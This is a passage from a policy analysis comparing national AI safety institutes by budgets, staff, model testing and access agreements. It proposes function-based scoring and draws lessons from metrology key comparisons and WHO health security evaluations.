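Comparing headcounts also requires a common definition. The British figure counts only technical staff, while the Japanese one includes everyone, even part-timers. NIST reports 93 positions and 82 full-time equivalents for its AI work in 2026, but both figures cover far more than the US centre. For a funder, headcount is nearly irrelevant because the researchers work elsewhere. It matters more for a standards body, which needs its own experts, although a small team can produce a guideline that thousands of people use.

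**Computing power** usually limits evaluators less than staffing does, since running a test can take fewer resources than building it. It matters more for research on training methods. It can also matter for funders that share it with grant holders, as the Alignment Project does. However, computing power is hard to attribute to one institute because several users often share the same machines. DSIT reports the launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, but it would be wrong to count all of it as the UK institute's.

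Companies can also donate computing, which doesn't appear in a budget. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to HM Treasury. That is twice the £100 million the government is spending on the lab. The lab is separate from the UK institute, but a similar gift to an evaluator could greatly expand its work. It would also make the evaluator depend on the companies whose models it tests.

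The number of models tested is a natural measure of an evaluator's output, but the published counts use different units. DSIT says the UK institute has tested more than 30 models, while NIST said the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. One model can go through several evaluations, and one evaluation can cover several models, so these figures don't show which institute tested more models. The UK figure may also be out of date, since a minister had already given it as over 30 in 2025.

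Neither count distinguishes an afternoon of automated questions from weeks of red-teaming. A standards body scores even lower on this indicator, because it might spend months testing one model to check a method, which would add only one to the count.

Publications are a more useful indicator for standards bodies, whose guidelines must be public to have any effect, although adoption matters much more than the number of documents. They are also a fair indicator for funders if one counts papers by grant holders and allows a few years for the research. They are a poor indicator for evaluators, which may have to keep their most important results secret.

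**Access agreements** show that a developer was willing to cooperate when it signed, but it may not stay willing. On 14 July 2026 DSIT reported that the UK institute had secured agreements with the major frontier developers. Seven weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with" developers and the US government, according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*. This suggests that the US government affected how much access the agreements secured.

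An evaluator would do better to report the share of major new models it tested before release, such as eight of the ten released in a year. Readers would learn much more from this than from the number of agreements. Standards bodies and funders need pre-release access less, because they can do much of their work with models that are already public.

Legal powers matter when a developer refuses to cooperate. The EU AI Office's safety unit can use them, which should make its access to models more secure, but only for models the EU AI Act covers and only if the unit has enough testers to use that access. A research funder is not weaker for lacking these powers, because it has no reason to recall a model.

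### Judging the EU AI Office by an evaluator's milestones

Setup speed is another possible indicator, and CFG used it to argue that the EU AI Office was poorly designed to be a safety institute. The British body published its first progress report after 81 days, and the American one hired Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety after 74 days. After more than 104 days, the EU AI Office still had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist.

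CFG started counting when each body announced its senior leadership. For the UK, that was June 2023, when the body was still a taskforce, five months before the government announced the institute. For the US, it was February 2024, three months after the announcement, so the time spent finding a director didn't count. CFG also tried counting from when each body was funded and announced, and the Office fell even further behind, so the choice of starting date doesn't explain the gap.

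The milestones are a bigger problem. A progress report and a senior hire are different achievements, and a new research team would want both early. CFG also credits the British taskforce with hiring people with more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier AI companies. That total could mean five people with ten years each or 50 people with one year each, and it doesn't measure whether a regulator is ready to enforce a law.

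The Office's early milestones were legal. As CSIS pointed out, the AI Act required codes of practice for developers of the most capable models by 2 May 2025. The final code came out that July, about two months late. The missed deadline is a fairer criticism of the Office as a regulator than a vacancy in its first summer, and it suggests a moderate delay rather than an unworkable design.

CFG's comparison is still reasonable evidence about the safety unit. A unit that tests frontier models needs someone to lead it, and going more than three months without a head was a real setback. But the Office had far more other duties than the British and American bodies, and its leaders may have given the legal work priority. The delay supports CFG's doubts about whether the Office could do an institute's job, but it doesn't show that the Office was slower at the job the law had given it.

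### Do published indices score the institutes?

The best-known AI indices don't seem to solve these problems, because they compare whole countries. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical report on AI, covered the institutes mainly by recording which governments had launched or pledged one. This helps track their spread but doesn't measure what they can do.

The AGILE Index, which scores countries on AI governance, comes closer because it considers whether a country has governance bodies. It combines this with many other indicators, such as a country's laws and its level of AI development, so a country's score may not reflect how strong its safety institute is. The yes-or-no research criterion in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* doesn't score institutes either.

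An index that scored institutes would need much better data than most of them publish. The table of budgets and staff above has no confirmed budget for several institutes and no confirmed headcount for the US centre. Filling these gaps with estimates or zeros would make the ranking depend partly on which institutes publish their figures.

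## Should institutes be compared only within their type?

Comparing institutes only within their type makes sense for budgets and staff numbers, but it is too strict for most of the questions people ask. It would rule out comparing how the UK institute and the US centre test models, because the UK institute is mainly an evaluator and the US centre is mainly a standards body, even though both test models from the same companies. It is usually better to compare one function at a time, such as testing, and to include every public body that performs it.

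### The case for staying within types

A comparison means little unless the indicator measures the same thing in each institute. Budgets do not do this across types, but an extra £10 million would buy roughly the same kind of thing for each of two evaluators.

Political scientists have long had this problem when comparing countries. Germany and the United States both have a president, but the German president's role is largely ceremonial and the chancellor runs the government. The American president and the German chancellor are therefore functional equivalents, meaning they do much the same job under different names. Similarly, the closest French equivalents of the UK institute's cyber testers probably work at ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, rather than in the offices that steer the French institute.

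In his 1970 article *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, the political scientist Giovanni Sartori described a related mistake, which he called conceptual stretching. Researchers who wanted to cover more countries were making their terms vaguer until they fitted everywhere. He recommended climbing a "ladder of abstraction" instead, which means dropping some of a term's defining properties so that it covers more cases. Researchers who do this have to accept that they then learn less from the term about each case.

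Only a few institutes fit the definition "government body that tests frontier models with its own staff". About a dozen fit the broader definition "government body with a technical mandate on AI risks", but fitting it doesn't imply that an institute tests models. Someone who ranks all twelve by headcount, as if every employee were a tester, is using the broad definition to select institutes and the narrow one to interpret them. Sorting the institutes into types brings back narrower definitions, so each comparison covers fewer institutes but can assume more about what they do.

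### Why the rule is too strict

Dividing the institutes into four types leaves very few in each. Even a generous sorting gives four evaluators (the UK, South Korean and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office's safety unit), two standards bodies (the US and Japan), two funders (Canada and Singapore) and three coordination networks (France, Germany and India). A ranking of standards bodies or of funders would therefore have only two places. Only 11 of the 55 possible pairs of institutes fall within a type.

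The groups could also easily change, because several of the classifications are doubtful. The US centre could defensibly be classed as an evaluator, which would leave Japan's institute with no others in its group. Comparing within types doesn't fully compare like with like either, because most institutes are hybrids. If the American and Japanese budgets were compared as those of two standards bodies, the American one would still include a lot of testing and the Japanese one very little.

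Institutes can also change type. Japan and Canada are both building testing teams, and if they succeed, a 2028 ranking of evaluators would include different institutes from a 2026 ranking. An institute could then move up or down without changing its own work.

A government could also choose the type in which its institute looks best, because nobody assigns types officially and institutes describe their own work. A government whose institute has no testers could call it a coordination network and not have to explain their absence. There is no sign that any government does this today, perhaps because so little depends on the comparisons. More would depend on them if the International Network tied membership or influence to the results.

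The original argument that an indicator should measure the same thing on both sides of a comparison still holds. But it seems better to apply it to functions than to types, because an institute has only one type but can perform several functions.

### Comparing functions instead of institutes

To compare countries by function, an analyst lists the functions and assesses how well each country performs each one, whichever body does the work. Under testing, the British entry would include the UK institute and any relevant testers at the National Cyber Security Centre. The American entry would include the US centre and the agencies that help it with classified tests. The French entry would include the AI evaluators at the French institute's four member bodies, so it would no longer matter much whether those evaluators count as the institute's staff. Each country would then have a functional profile,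 with a separate score for each function and no total.

This approach can handle hybrids, and it removes the incentive to pick a flattering type. It takes more work, though, because someone has to find all the bodies involved, and some are intelligence agencies that won't answer. It also scores countries rather than institutes, so a finance ministry deciding on its institute's budget still needs to know which part of the national score the institute is responsible for.

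Many readers will want a single number anyway. The usual way to get one is a weighted score, in which each function's score *s* is multiplied by a weight *w* for its importance, and the results are added up:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

The following example uses three invented countries with scores from 1 to 5.

| Country | Testing | Guidance | Research | Coordination | Total, equal weights | Total, testing counted twice |
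|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

B is ahead with equal weights, and A is ahead if testing counts twice. With equal weights, A's three-point lead in testing cancels out B's three-point lead in guidance, so B wins only because of its extra point for coordination. Coordination is probably the cheapest of the four functions, and few people would want it to decide the ranking.

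Subtracting B's total from A's gives the exact condition for A to lead:

3 × (testing weight) > 3 × (guidance weight) + (coordination weight)

If guidance and coordination each have a weight of 1, A leads when testing has a weight above 1⅓. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about how important testing is, so we can't tell from the data alone whether A or B is better.

C ranks below both A and B under any positive weights. It ties with A on three functions and scores four points lower on testing. It scores lower than B on three functions and ties on the fourth. In general, one country ranks above another under any positive weights if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. That ranking also holds if the scale changes, for example if a 5 becomes worth ten times as much as a 4.

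A's lead over C depends on testing alone, so it would disappear if A had exaggerated what its testers can do. B's lead is less sensitive to scoring mistakes because it comes from three functions.

An index that reports a total score should therefore publish the range of weights for which each ranking holds. With real countries, this method would probably separate established programmes from beginners fairly often, but rarely settle the order among the leaders. This is less satisfying than a league table, but a league table is more precise only because someone chose a particular set of weights.

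### Comparing resources with assigned tasks

Another option is to compare each institute's resources with what its assigned tasks require. This would be fairer to an institute with a narrow job, which needs less money than one with many tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated this for the US centre in 2026, after the release of Mythos Preview.

IFP estimated that the centre had about $15 million available for fiscal year 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. It also estimated the cost of two versions of the centre. A "limited" version, at $26 million a year, would test new models for the most serious risks, write basic standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. An "equipped" version,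 at $84 million, could do everything the administration had asked for, including working closely with intelligence agencies and helping to set up a centre for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks.

| Funding | Share of limited version ($26m) | Share of equipped version ($84m) |
|---|---|---|
| $10m, without the loan | 38% | 12% |
| $15m, with the loan | 58% | 18% |
| $27m, IFP's figure for the 2027 request | 104% | 32% |

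The centre had 58% or 18% of what it needed, depending on how much of its job one expected it to do. The loan also affects these figures. Officials agreed to it before the centre had its current mandate, and for a narrower purpose, but IFP counts it because much of the work is the same.

IFP's method is reasonably transparent. It grouped the tasks in the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's announcement into four areas, then estimated the staff each would need by talking to people at evaluation organisations and looking at bodies such as the UK institute. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for every employee, or about $350,000 a year with other employment and running costs. The four areas total $52 million for the equipped version. The largest is developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million, which is enough for about 70 people at $350,000 each.

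IFP got from $52 million to $84 million by adding support staff, 10% for overheads, and then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. With IFP's ratio of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, the total would be only about $74 million to $79 million, so the rest presumably pays for leadership or other staff outside that ratio. IFP may also have counted some running costs twice, because the $350,000 per person already includes them. These problems are small compared with the uncertainty about how many people the centre needs.

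A more serious weakness is that IFP assumes tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so the centre could move engineers to other work once it has built them. The UK institute's experience suggests that tests may need updating much sooner, since an OpenAI model solved the institute's hardest cyber range on first use. If tests become too easy that quickly, even $84 million might be too little to replace them, unless other agencies or private evaluators build many of the new ones.

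IFP also calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain gives its institute. That figure is hard to reproduce, because the US federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government, and four times the UK institute's £60 million to £66 million a year is around $350 million. Even with the right number, the comparison isn't very useful, because testing a model costs a large country about the same as a small one.

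The bigger problem with using this approach across countries is that governments write the task lists. If one government asks its institute only to publish an annual report and gives it $1 million to do so, the institute has 100% of what it needs. By this measure it would be better resourced than the US centre, although it couldn't test anything. A government could also raise its institute's score by removing tasks from the list.

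Comparing countries this way would also require using the same method to estimate the resources needed for each country's tasks, and nobody seems to have tried. Japan comes closest to having the necessary figures, with about 30 staff in March 2026 against a planned 100, but its government set that target, while IFP set the American one. The measure is still useful for checking whether a government is serious about its own mandate and for tracking one institute over time.

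### How measurement laboratories compare themselves

National metrology institutes keep their countries' standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage. They can compare themselves by measuring the same thing and checking whether their results agree, which is much better than comparing budgets or staff numbers.

Measurement institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement in 1999 under the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). By January 2021 it covered institutes from 63 member states and 39 associates, according to AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*. The institutes recognise each other's calibration certificates, so a manufacturer doesn't have to get its instruments recalibrated in every country where it sells its products. According to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), this recognition also gives governments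 a technical basis for agreements on trade and regulation.

The evidence for this trust comes from exercises called key comparisons. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out how they work:

1. A committee of specialists chooses a measurement that tests the main techniques in a field, and one laboratory, the pilot, runs the comparison.
2. The pilot writes a protocol and finds a transfer standard, which is an object that every participant can measure, such as a metal weight.
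3. The object usually travels from laboratory to laboratory. Each one measures it with its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty.
4. The pilot calculates a reference value, using a method that the protocol described in advance.
5. Each laboratory's "degree of equivalence" is the distance between its result and the reference value, along with the uncertainty of that distance.

Suppose a laboratory's result for a one-kilogram weight is 20 micrograms above the reference value. If the uncertainty of that difference is 30 micrograms, the laboratory agrees with the others within the stated uncertainty. If the uncertainty is only 5 micrograms, the laboratory has either made a measurement error or understated its uncertainty.

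This allows very different laboratories to take part. A small one can report a large uncertainty and still do well, because the comparison checks whether its claims about itself are accurate. The laboratories also don't have to use the same method, because BIPM's stated purpose is to compare what each of them can do, and requiring identical conditions would defeat that purpose.

Several other rules make the comparisons more trustworthy. A laboratory generally can't withdraw a bad result, although it can take part in a later comparison if it thinks the result was unrepresentative. The protocol must state which claims a good result would support. Peers also review each laboratory's quality system and declared capabilities, as BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) describes, and the results go into a public database.

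Regional organisations run their own versions, ideally with at least two laboratories that also took part in the global one, so that the others can link their results to the same reference value. AI institutes could do the same. If Kenya and another member of the International Network tested a model alongside several African countries outside it, those countries could see how their results compared with the whole Network's.

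The main drawback is time. BIPM allows up to 18 months for the object to circulate and normally expects results in about three years. Its *Key Comparison Report Template* (2022) describes comparisons of mass as "usually multi-year efforts". A frontier model would be badly out of date by then. But AI institutes can all download the same open-weight model on the same day, so circulation, the slowest part of the process, would take almost no time.

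### The AI institutes' own attempts

The International Network has already tried something similar. In its pilot exercise in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores, in per cent:

| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
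|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's mathematics score was at first more than six points below the American one. The three teams shared their code and records, read the model's answers together, and found they were extracting its final answers differently and allowing it different lengths of reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after they fixed these differences. Even then, the British and American scores were 1.6 points apart, about twice the combined uncertainty that the two institutes reported. Singapore reported no uncertainty, so a metrologist couldn't have judged whether its score agreed with the others.

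The tests used grade-school word problems, which the model nearly always solved. Three of the most experienced institutes still got different results on their first try, so differences between institutes are probably larger on harder tests.

The reading scores differed because the American team chose to ask the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it simple ones. If these were measurements of a metal weight, the natural reference value would be near the average, which is about 78%. Using that value here would make the American score look five points too high, even though the American institute had probably come closest to finding out how well the model could do.

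In metrology, a committee can decide that no reference value is appropriate, and the laboratories then report how far each pair of their results differs, as BIPM notes. AI institutes could do the same until they agree on what they are trying to measure.

The exercise on AI agents in July 2025 was bigger but less useful as a comparison of institutes. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the common set-up, which included ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each team then changed different settings, such as the instructions or the tools the agent could use, and others helped to analyse the results. This was an efficient way to learn about settings, but less helpful for finding out whether one team would reproduce another's results.

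Some of their findings would help in designing a proper comparison. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference for these models, and ten attempts reduced the uncertainty little more than five did. The test environments were not fully reliable. In Intercode, the easier of the two benchmarks, a search found signs of errors such as missing files in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A participant with a better-built environment could have reported a higher score for the same model.

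Seah and colleagues are also inconsistent about which model performed worse at higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random. They attribute the drop to Model E in their analysis, but to Model F in their list of findings. In metrology, the participants, a working group and several officials review a report before publication, which ought to catch most slips like this.

In the other half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests and other members checked the scores in their own languages. Two AI models graded the answers. Canada's annotators, working in Farsi, disagreed with one model on 22% of the tasks and with the other on 27%. This is a good reason to compare how institutes grade answers as well as how they run tests. Two institutes could run a model in exactly the same way and still publish different results because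 only one relied on the automatic grades.

### Shared practice since 2025

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the first best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses the disagreements in the pilot. It distinguishes between scoring a model's answers and getting the model to produce them. The scoring should always be the same, since otherwise the comparison partly measures the graders. How far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Someone testing whether a particular prompt works should keep it fixed, while someone looking for the limits of a model's ability may need a different prompt for each model.

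By this standard, the differences in extracting mathematics answers were mistakes, but the differences in the reading instructions could be legitimate. A key comparison for AI could use identical scoring and let each institute draw out the model's best performance in its own way, as metrology laboratories use their own methods. The comparison would then measure how well each institute does this, which matters a great deal when a dangerous model appears.

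To prevent a common form of score inflation, the guide also says that evaluators should try out prompts on one part of a benchmark and report results only on questions they haven't used before. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, which leaves 20 to 30 test questions on a benchmark of 100. With 25 questions and a model that answers about half of them correctly, the standard error is 10 percentage points, which is too large to tell most institutes apart. A comparison would need much bigger benchmarks or a smaller share for tuning, and the guide allows different splits.

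A comparison based only on this guide would miss most of what makes an evaluator valuable. The guide covers automated tests that others have already built, but not red-teaming, AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. It would therefore exclude most of the UK institute's cyber range testing of Mythos Preview. The members plan to work on AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

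That work will be harder. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system to several agents adds more sources of variation, and called the result "a mess". A metal weight has the same mass in the laboratory and in the factory, but good agreement between institutes on a simulated network wouldn't prove that any of them could predict what a model would do on a real one.

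Institutes also can't share some tests. In a companion paper to the guide, the Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold details such as datasets on chemical and biological weapons. Members could still compare themselves on harmless tasks that need similar skills, or a few members with the right security clearances could run a separate comparison. Neither would fully replace a comparison on the dangerous material.

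The members' motives may be another obstacle. Laboratories that measure mass all benefit if everyone agrees on the kilogram. NIST writes that, in the Network, the US centre "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and wants to counter authoritarian influence. A government that also uses the Network to promote its own methods may be reluctant to publish a poor result, though honest joint measurement is still possible. The rule against withdrawing results would probably matter more for AI institutes than for metrology laboratories.

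The Network's exercises so far are closest to what metrologists call pilot studies, which they use to explore a new field or train staff. BIPM doesn't normally accept pilot study results alone as support for a laboratory's claims about its abilities. It would be unfair to treat the Network's scores alone as evidence of an institute's abilities, especially since the Network's members said they were mainly studying methods.

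### What health security evaluations add

A key comparison for AI would not measure how well a country funds research, writes guidance or coordinates its agencies. The World Health Organization (WHO) covers many functions at once in its Joint External Evaluations, which began in 2016 and assess how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies.

The evaluations are voluntary. A country first assesses itself, with input from all the ministries and agencies involved. A team of foreign and international experts then visits for about a week, questions the national experts and tries to agree on the scores with them. The current version covers 19 areas, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response, each with several indicators. Scores run from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity that the country can sustain). The team publishes a report with recommendations.

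The most useful feature for AI is that the scores belong to functions. Evaluators want to know whether the country can identify a dangerous pathogen, and it doesn't matter much whether the laboratory belongs to the health ministry or a university. Each score also has a written description, so a 3 should mean roughly the same thing in two countries with very different institutions. A scale for testing AI models might look like this:

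1. No public body has staff who can run an evaluation.
2. Staff can run other people's tests on public models.
3. Staff can adapt tests, report their uncertainty and explain why their results differ from another country's.
4. Staff build their own tests for at least one serious risk and can use them on a new model within weeks.
5. The country has done this for several years, across several risks, and could continue if a few key people left.

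Access to unreleased models should be scored separately from testing. If the two shared a scale, the British score for testing would have fallen in September 2026 even though the testers were as good as before.

The WHO's reports don't reduce a country to one number, but Resolve to Save Lives, a health non-profit, averaged the scores and converted them into a figure out of 100. Anyone who publishes functional profiles for AI should expect others to do the same, and may as well also publish how different weights would change the overall score.

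In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues compared countries' evaluation scores with how quickly the countries detected COVID-19 and how many people died, and found no correlation. This doesn't prove that the evaluations were worthless, because rich countries, which tended to score higher, also had older populations and more international travel, and probably counted deaths better. A country with excellent laboratories can also have leaders who ignore their findings. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a country with a high score for AI testing would handle a dangerous model well.

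Visits by foreign experts would be harder to arrange for AI, because a health ministry can show visitors most of its laboratories, but an AI evaluator may keep its best tests in rooms they can't enter. The scores also come out of a discussion with the country being assessed, which encourages honest self-criticism but can produce flattering results.

A joint exercise could check some of the scores. For example, the Network could choose a newly released open-weight model without warning and give every member two weeks to assess the same risk. Each country would submit its result and uncertainty before seeing the others', and the organisers would publish them all. A country that claimed a 4 for testing but submitted nothing would need to explain why, while one that claimed a 2 but found something everyone else had missed would deserve a higher score.
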